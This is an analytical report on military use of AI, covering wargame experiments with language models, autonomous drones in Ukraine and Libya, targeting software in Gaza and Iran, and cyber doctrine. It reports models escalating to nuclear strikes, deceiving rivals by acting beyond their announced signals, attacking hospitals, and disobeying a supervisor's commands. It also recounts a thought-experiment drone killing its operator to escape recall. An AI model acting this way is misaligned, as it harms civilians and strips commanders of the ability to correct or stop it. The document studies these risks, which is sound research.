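A state that wants to leave something to chance can do so within limits, as in the game with the two roads. Suppose Red announces that it will run a lottery each day Blue's ships remain in a certain strait, with a 1% chance that Red's battery will fire on them. The chance that it has fired rises to almost 10% after ten days, so the pressure on Blue grows. When the ships leave, Red turns the lottery off.

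### Answers without consequences

Most of these participants judged machines that didn't exist, and none faced the consequences of their choices. A captain under fire has less time to think than a student filling in a questionnaire, and may have superiors who expect him to use the system. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve such weapons even when they don't trust them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine afterward. A survey can't easily reproduce that temptation, because respondents aren't blamed for wrong answers.

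The experiments also involved few decisions. Participants in the airplane task made ten, while an officer using a real system might make hundreds in a day and grow used to approving its recommendations. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), decision-support systems influence how people respond to each recommendation and also increase the number of lawful targets an army can find and attack.

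The military samples are American, Israeli and Finnish, and the legislators are British. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in Chinese and Russian cities, but ordinary citizens don't write military orders. Some of the data are also old for a fast-moving technology. The nine-country experiment dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The researchers mostly varied how much authority the machine had, how accurate it was and what damage it did. They didn't ask officers to choose between an agent that stops when it reaches a goal and an otherwise identical one that keeps looking for advantages. A survey could offer that choice by describing two agents with the same accuracy and human supervision, one ordered to "keep enemy aircraft out of this sector until 6 p.m." and the other to "improve our position in the air".

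## Experiments with agents told to win

Researchers can put an agent in a simulated war, tell it what counts as winning, and record what it does, whereas a survey can only describe an agent that keeps looking for advantages. Most of these experiments use ordinary commercial language models, but in one line of work researchers have trained agents to fly fighter aircraft.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

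The most detailed experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) acted as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a signal (what it said it would do) and an action (what it would do) without seeing the rival's choices. The signal and the action did not have to match. The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, from lowest to highest: eight concessions, ranging from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture; a return to the positions held before the crisis; eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps; and ten nuclear steps, the last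 of which was an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a nuclear strike on a military target. That figure may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because Payne counts every step from that level upward, including threats to destroy cities. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* stresses that the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear action one to three steps above what the model had chosen.

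No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave up anything they had held at the start.

The agents also deceived each other. At the low end of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. An agent like this might surprise an enemy, but a government offering a ceasefire needs the enemy to believe the offer.

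### What deadlines changed

Payne calls nine of the games "open-ended", meaning that they had no deadline. They still stopped after 40 turns, or earlier if one side gained enough territory. The models were trying to win in all 21 games, so the experiment doesn't compare an open-ended objective with a bounded mission.

Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

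| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and its rivals took advantage. When there was a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game. In its reasoning for the last turn of one game, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover".

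GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games but lost all four that had no deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the wins had fallen at random, it would have lost all four only about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. One briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike, and another that defeat would destroy the regime, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

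In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, one turn before the deadline, it chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war. A commander would find this game especially worrying, because the first 18 turns would have given good reason to expect continued restraint.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a simpler game. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games, but in all 80 games in which the agents knew that play would last exactly ten periods. Game theorists would expect this. Players who will meet again have a reason to cooperate, because a betrayal now brings retaliation later. No one can retaliate after the last period, so each player expects to be betrayed then. This gives them less reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier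 period, back to the start.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make military agents safer by giving their missions an expiry time. The danger is greatest when success depends entirely on who is ahead at the end, as it did for the agent holding the bridge until noon. An agent that only has to patrol until 6 p.m. gains nothing from a desperate attack at 5:59, but an agent scored on who holds the sector at 6 p.m. may need limits on its means as well as its time.

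### A game that rewards escalation

Payne's rules gave the models good reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. Threats to destroy cities counted at full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers attached to the options, but they could see who was gaining territory.

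Under these rules, a concession usually meant losing territory. A government that wanted to settle a border dispute with few losses might have welcomed a return to pre-crisis positions, but the game could not score that as a success.

The models' training may also have contributed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, write that books on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models are trained on those texts but on few records of the private discussions in which officials express doubts. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on earlier experiments of this kind, is less sure of the cause. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, adding that researchers don't really know why (Futurism's *Drop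 'Em If You Got 'Em*). Panda and Reddie also note that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

### The same question five times

A model that escalates when a game rewards it might give calmer advice when someone asks for a recommendation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models from American and Chinese companies. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Every model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

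In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2% of its answers.

Payne's 95% is far higher than this result, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap exists because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides, and if every decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards in Payne's game and from rivals that had already escalated.

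Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked such a question only once would not know that the model might answer very differently if asked again.

Some of this variation may come from the test itself, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes a model's answers more varied. They also had no human answers for comparison, and five staff officers might disagree just as much. But a commander expects a single officer to give the same advice when asked the same question twice in one morning.

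Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, with all five of its answers agreeing on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues cite the experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

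### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

Armies also have to limit what they attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 respected the legal rule against attacking civilian targets. In each of 90 simulations, a single model played six invented countries for 14 days after one of them had attacked another.

Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in 17% of its simulations. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Llama in 67%. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions, but even one deliberate attack on a hospital can be a war crime. Llama averaged about 3.5 such strikes per simulation, in which the six countries together could take up to 252 actions besides sending messages.

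Strikes on civilians became more common as the war went on, rising from a 2.5% chance per day in each simulation during the first four days to 25% during the last five. This might be a reason to keep an agent's missions short. However, the models had been told the simulation would end on day 14, so the deadline may have contributed to the increase.

Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if lives depended on them, but neither ordered them to win nor forbade attacks on civilians. Half the available options were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. A real army's orders would forbid attacks on civilians, and the study doesn't test whether the models would have obeyed.

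### Telling an agent to hold back

Drinkall adapted the design of an experiment in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which five models played eight invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Companies have since replaced all of those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still use Rivera's design.

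Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested a simple remedy by giving a small model, Mistral 7B, nearly the same game. In one version, they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about ways to de-escalate before acting. This cut the model's average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by up to 48%.

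Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. If they are right, a state that finds its agents too aggressive may simply rewrite their instructions. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. An agent that never escalates could also lose, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines.

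Written instructions may also fail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

### Head-on attacks in a dogfight

The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials learned by playing, whereas language models learn mostly from text and nobody trains them specifically to win wars. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams enter software pilots in simulated gun battles between F-16s. The winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot.

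Heron's agent won many of its fights by flying straight at its opponent and firing in the seconds before they passed each other. Air Force training rules forbid human pilots to attack this way because they might collide. If each head-on pass carried a 1% chance of collision, a figure invented for illustration, a pilot who made 200 passes in training would have an 87% chance of colliding at least once. The simulation didn't include the rule, and a crash destroyed only a simulated aircraft. The simulation also gave the agent its opponent's exact position at every moment, which no real pilot has.

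DARPA's next program, Air Combat Evolution, put agents in control of a real aircraft, a modified F-16 known as the X-62A. The engineers built in the training rules that the simulation had left out, such as keeping a minimum distance from other aircraft. Two human pilots sat on board and could switch the agent off. Agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022. When the team moved on to dogfights, it practiced defensive maneuvers before attacks. In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot and came within about 2,000 feet of it. The safety pilots did not have to take over during these fights.

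The Air Force and DARPA thus accepted agents with fewer ways to win once real people could die. Their choice is better evidence of what armed forces want than anything a language model does in a game, because they are the buyers. But these rules were for training flights with people on board. A commander who sends an uncrewed jet into a real war may care much less about a collision and could allow head-on attacks again.

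### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing at a US Air Force test wing, told a conference in London about an AI drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission to strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because his refusals kept it from earning points. After its designers taught it not to kill him, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

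News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any real agent has behaved, but it illustrates Soares's argument that a score-maximizing agent may try to block a recall order. The drone's goal can also never be completed, because it can always earn more points by destroying another site.

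### Officers and machine advice

Commanders may ignore aggressive advice from an AI or follow it too readily. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an example of each from exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, which used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a classified network. In one exercise, students discussing a Chinese cyberattack settled on a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. In the other, a team adopted a plan from the model that needed more resources than the team had. When the players discovered the problem half an hour later, one said, "The machine said it was okay."

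Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, but it does show why an agent's aggressiveness in a simulation can't reveal how aggressively an army would use it. The simulations also can't show what states will buy. A defense ministry that saw Payne's results might refuse to buy such agents or demand tighter limits on them. It might also want them, because GPT-5.2 won most of its games once it stopped holding back.

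### The missing experiment

None of these studies puts the same agent through the same crisis twice, once with an order to win and once with a limited aim. Suppose Red has seized an island from Blue. Researchers could first order Blue's agent to improve Blue's position as much as it can, then rerun the crisis with an order to get Red off the island and stop. The model, the forces and the rival would stay the same. The game would have to continue after Red leaves, so that researchers can see what the agent does next.

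Two more versions would pair each order with a ban on attacking Red's mainland. With all four, researchers could tell whether narrowing the goal alone prevents attacks on the mainland or the agent also needs the ban. They would record how often Red left the island, whether the agent stopped, whether it obeyed a ceasefire order halfway through, and how much the results varied between runs. They should keep the final turn secret, since a known deadline could change the results.

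If half the agents told to win attacked the mainland and only 30% of those given a limited aim did, researchers would need more than 90 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so 21 games would not be enough.

The results would help to estimate *a*, the advantage of open-ended agents over limited ones in the two-state game. If the limited agent got Red off the island about as often as the open-ended one, a government that wanted only the island would have no reason to tell its agent to do more. But Red might learn that the limited agent always stops and exploit this, much as Claude exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. Then *a* would be larger, and governments would be more tempted to remove the limits.

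Officers could then command both agents in a series of games and choose which one to use in the next. Their choices would be closer to a real purchasing decision than the agents' behavior alone.

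## How autonomous weapons have been used in recent wars

Officers at war already choose which autonomous weapons to use and how much to let them do. Their choices are better evidence of what states want than military exercises are, though armies keep most of the details secret. For each weapon, the useful facts are who chose its goal, what it could attack, over what area and for how long, and who could stop it.

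Armies can expand their use of autonomy by requiring less human approval, attacking more targets per day, or giving their machines broader goals. An army can do one of these without the others. It might triple its daily strikes, for instance, while an officer still approves each one. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing software that recommends targets, software that guides a weapon over its last stretch of flight, and weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack. They argue that criticism of one type doesn't always apply to the others.

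### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli with the help of Turkish weapons and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

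The panel established much less than news outlets reported when they announced that robots had hunted people for the first time. According to the documents collected in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it is unclear whether any attack took place without a data link to an operator. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the panel didn't say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The offensive also involved howitzers and rocket launchers, so casualties are hard to attribute to any one weapon.

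Two experts quoted by The Verge read the same passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought only that they could have. A Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether its operator or its software picks the target, Kallenborn pointed out, so witnesses and video can't show which one did.

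Even if the drones did pick their targets, each had one warhead and one battery, so it could strike only once and search only for a limited time. The risk to civilians also depends on the type of target. Israel's Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, but it looks for radar signals, which a child doesn't emit. The Kargu-2 has a much shorter flight, but its maker advertises it for use against people, and software may mistake a child for a soldier.

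### How jamming automates the last stretch

The war in Ukraine shows more clearly why a drone might need to attack without a data link. Both sides use many first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming drowns out the pilot's radio signal, and the interference gets worse as the drone approaches its target.

If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the target and a jammer beside the target transmits with the same power, the drone receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. Because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the pilot's when the drone is one kilometer from the target, and 361 times as strong at 500 meters. Hills and trees also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail just after the pilot has found the target.

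CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes one remedy for jamming, an add-on module that is often just a camera and a chip. It helps the pilot recognize a target and lock onto it, and the software then steers the drone the rest of the way. At 100 kilometers per hour, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target, so the software doesn't need information about why that particular vehicle should be hit. Jamming therefore gives the army a reason to automate the final approach, but not to change the mission.

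According to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, both sides adopted fiber-optic cables before turning to AI. The cables let a pilot steer a drone all the way to its target despite jamming. These armies mostly wanted to hit what the pilot had seen, since an army that wanted machines with more discretion would have had little interest in a cable.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls the use of AI in Ukraine's drones "partial in scope". A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes it as "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. His examples are tracking, assisted navigation and guidance on the last stretch to the target.

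In early 2025, these modules were still rare. Breaking Defense (2025) put the number of drones that had them at around 10,000, or 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases, though the true total may have been much higher. CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. Each would be three or four times as likely to hit its target as an ordinary drone, so a fleet with AI guidance on half its drones would get 2 to 2.5 times as many hits as a fleet of the same size without it. This was Ukraine's goal rather than what it fielded, but the gain is large enough to explain why an army would give up the chance to call off an attack in its last seconds.

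### Weapons that look for their own targets

If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, the software has to find one. Long-range weapons face this problem most often. Russia's Geran-4 and Geran-5 attack drones can now navigate without satellite signals by matching images of the terrain, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Terrain matching alone doesn't let a weapon choose what to hit. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026) notes that American Tomahawk missiles navigated in a similar way in the 1980s.

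The same study reports that Russia also uses weapons that lock onto targets automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact. It cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets. These are the most autonomous weapons reported in the war by late 2026.

It is harder to show that a particular weapon picked its own target. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but an "autonomous guidance system" may only navigate. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports stronger evidence. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computing module with readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of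 a drone. The software shows what the drone could recognize, but the same equipment can help a pilot lock onto a target, so, as with the Kargu-2, it is uncertain whether the drone chose its own target.

A weapon that searches for targets also makes mistakes that a locked-on drone avoids. Suppose one searches a district with 5 military trucks and 200 civilian ones. If its software recognizes 90% of the military trucks and mistakes 3% of the civilian ones for military, it will on average identify 4.5 military trucks correctly and 6 civilian trucks as targets. Near the front line, where there is little civilian traffic, the same software would make far fewer of these mistakes. Limiting the search area therefore protects civilians more than the software's accuracy does.

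### Interceptors, ground robots and swarms

Speed is another reason to automate the end of a flight. Interceptor drones usually chase other drones from behind, but *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says* (Laichter, 2026) reports that an AI-guided one hit a jet-powered Geran-5 from the front.

An interceptor flying at 300 kilometers per hour can't catch a target flying at 500 from behind (both speeds are hypothetical). Head-on, they approach each other at 800 kilometers per hour, so a pilot who first sees the target at 400 meters has less than two seconds to steer. The software does the same job as the automatic gun on a warship, and its target is just as narrowly defined.

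Ukraine's Achilles brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE tested software that lets a robotic ground vehicle navigate by itself during a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). An earlier article, Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), appeared as TENCORE was preparing for mass production and takes the figure in its title from a combat unit's statistics. A brigade that tried the module and stopped using it would be less likely to make the news, so published figures probably overstate field results.

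Swarms, or groups of drones that coordinate with each other, have a short combat record. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with about three drones. Soldiers still set the mission by giving the drones a target, and the software worked out which drone should strike and when.

### Lavender and the Gospel

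Israel has used AI for years to recommend targets for people to approve. The Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender marks individuals as suspected militants. In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, who had recently stepped down as Israel's military chief, said a target-generating system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, about 730 times the earlier rate of about 50 a year.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war that began in October 2023, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

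A single officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking each person's sex would catch few of those mistakes.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. But a database can produce a list of names, and a rule requiring verification doesn't show how long officers spent verifying targets. The officers' account also warrants caution because they were anonymous.

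One of Abraham's sources also said that officers sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that Lavender then began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. If this is accurate, officers widened the set of people the army could attack by changing the definition, without Lavender acquiring any goal of its own.

### The war with Iran

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how the system combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. Officers can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance, and Maven suggests which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

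Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026)). American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

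These figures don't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. If each review took 20 minutes, fourteen officers working around the clock could get through 1,000 targets in a day. Many of the reviews were also done beforehand. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the United States had compiled its list of fixed targets over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

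One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. Albergotti's sources blame analysts who failed to notice that part of a military compound had become a school. According to The Decoder, one analyst did notice in 2019, but entered the change in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database. Yet EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. An out-of-date database could mislead a human and a machine equally, and the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so AI's role remains unclear.

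After this disaster, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says armed forces don't get features that prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians.

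Central Command also reportedly used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia find Houthi targets in Yemen, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026).

### Bounded strikes, unbounded campaigns

| System | Who chose the goal | Possible targets | Area and time | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a guidance module | The pilot | The object the pilot locked onto | The last stretch of one flight | The pilot, until the link fails |
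| Interceptor drone | Its crew | One incoming drone | One flight | Not reported |
| Russian drones said to select targets | Planners, before launch | Types of object the software recognizes | One flight | Possibly no one after launch |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Forces of the Tripoli government | Convoys and retreating fighters | One flight per drone | Not established |
| Ukrainian ground robot | The brigade | None, since the AI only navigates | One trip | Not reported |
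| Lavender and the Gospel | Israeli commanders | Suspected militants and buildings | Gaza, with no end date reported | Officers who approve strikes |
| Maven in Iran | American commanders | Any type of target officers ask for | Iran, with no end date reported | Officers who approve strikes |

None of the weapons in the table is known to have had an open-ended objective, but some other limits have loosened. In 2021 the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain types of military object, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. Russia's newest drones may attack without supervision and in places where civilians live, if the reports about them are right. The limit on time has loosened least, largely because a drone that explodes can't start another mission.

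Target-generating software has no such natural end, because it can always look for another target after a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

On March 11, after about 5,500 targets had been struck, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces struck some 7,500 more over the next four weeks. The war continued even though, according to O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

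The officers kept control of the software and could stop it whenever they liked. The danger is that a series of limited tasks can become an endless one if people keep asking for the next list. Limiting each strike doesn't prevent that. Commanders would also have to decide in advance how much damage was enough, or stop at a set date unless political leaders renewed the campaign.

### Choice or technology

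Some of these limits reflect what commanders wanted. A pilot who locks a drone onto a tank wants it to hit that tank, not choose another target on the way. An interceptor's crew likewise wants it to hit the target they assigned.

Human approval of each target is less secure. Object-recognition software already lets drones attack without human approval, and armies on both sides of the war in Ukraine have accepted less control in return for more hits. Where officers still approve each target, as in Iran, it is because their commanders have chosen to keep that step. That choice is easier when the communications link works and the target is stationary, such as a building.

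The narrow goals of drones are weak evidence about whether states would choose to limit the goals of more capable weapons. A small chip that recognizes trucks can't plan a campaign, so nobody has had to decide whether to let it. Planning software is a better test, but Albergotti reported in March 2026 that language models were not yet capable of suggesting strategies or making targeting decisions by themselves. People familiar with Palantir's plans told him that the company expects the models to do more of this work. Davidovic finds it unclear how much progress armies have made with agents that manage battles. She sees no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system that American forces also used in Iran, relies on a language model.

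Language models have improved since March, so commanders may soon have to choose for themselves whether to give an agent a limited or an open-ended goal. An officer could ask a planning agent for the ten best ways to close one missile factory, or tell it to keep Iran from ever rebuilding its missiles. The war has given American leaders a reason to want the open-ended goal.

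## How states use malware and AI agents in cyber operations

Governments have the most reason to give an AI agent an open-ended goal when the work never ends. Spying on foreign computers is work of this kind, because states break into each other's networks in peacetime as well as in war. Hostile states were linked to 200 cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

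Targets also change quickly, so a broad order stays useful for longer than a narrow one, much like an order to maintain air superiority over a sector. If a victim resets the password on a stolen account, an agent ordered only to copy files through that account has nothing left to do, but an agent ordered to find out what a rival's navy is planning can look for another way in.

Mistakes in cyber operations may also seem less damaging. A drone swarm that crosses a border can kill people immediately, and its owner can't easily deny sending it. Stealing files kills nobody directly, and the victim may need months to work out who did it. In the two-state game, both differences lower *D*, the harm to a state that loses control of its agents. With an advantage of 10 and a 15% chance of losing control, open-ended agents are a bad choice if *D* is 100 but a good one if it is 50.

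### Persistent engagement

In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement. Under the command's vision, which AFCEA quotes, its forces would "persistently contest malicious cyberspace actors" as close as possible to where attacks begin, and would no longer wait for an attack before responding. Lawfare describes the vision as an argument against the Obama administration's strategies, which relied on deterrence and international norms.

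Fischerkeller (2023), in *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, contrasts this with nuclear strategy. Nuclear weapons protect a country by influencing what its enemy thinks, so they can work without being launched. In his view, security in cyberspace comes from continuous campaigns that stay short of force. Brigadier General Jennifer Buckner, then the US Army's director of cyber, said that "you really have to be engaged all of the time" (C4ISRNET, *Why cyberspace demands an always on approach*, 2018).

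Persistent engagement has no end point, but it does have a threshold for success. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* defines success as holding down rivals' activity until its effects no longer matter strategically. A command that reaches this threshold can ease off, though it has to keep watching. Another article in Lawfare warns that persistent engagement becomes something quite different if either side seeks dominance over cyberspace instead of a stable balance. A command seeking dominance would never reach a point where it could ease off.

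Other limits still apply to each operation. Fischerkeller and Harknett, in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, describe a competition that stops short of physical damage or loss of life. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote that reducing the risk of escalation was "a critical part of the planning process", according to FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020). War on the Rocks explains that the command sends teams to look for intruders on a friendly country's networks at that country's invitation.

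Military lawyers also review cyber weapons before anyone uses them, and the defense secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. But approvals have become easier to get. In 2018 President Trump replaced a slow process involving several agencies with one that let him delegate more decisions to the defense secretary. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that a secret 2018 order from Trump let the CIA approve covert cyber operations without asking the White House each time. Neither change is known to have removed the end point from any single operation, so an officer under this endless doctrine may still get an order as narrow as "remove this group from this server by Friday".

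### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

Stuxnet's designers gave it several limits. Analysts at the security company Symantec found that it sabotaged only industrial controllers with a specific configuration, which matched the centrifuges at Natanz. A USB drive carrying it would infect at most three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading on June 24, 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, thought it looked as though government lawyers had helped design it.

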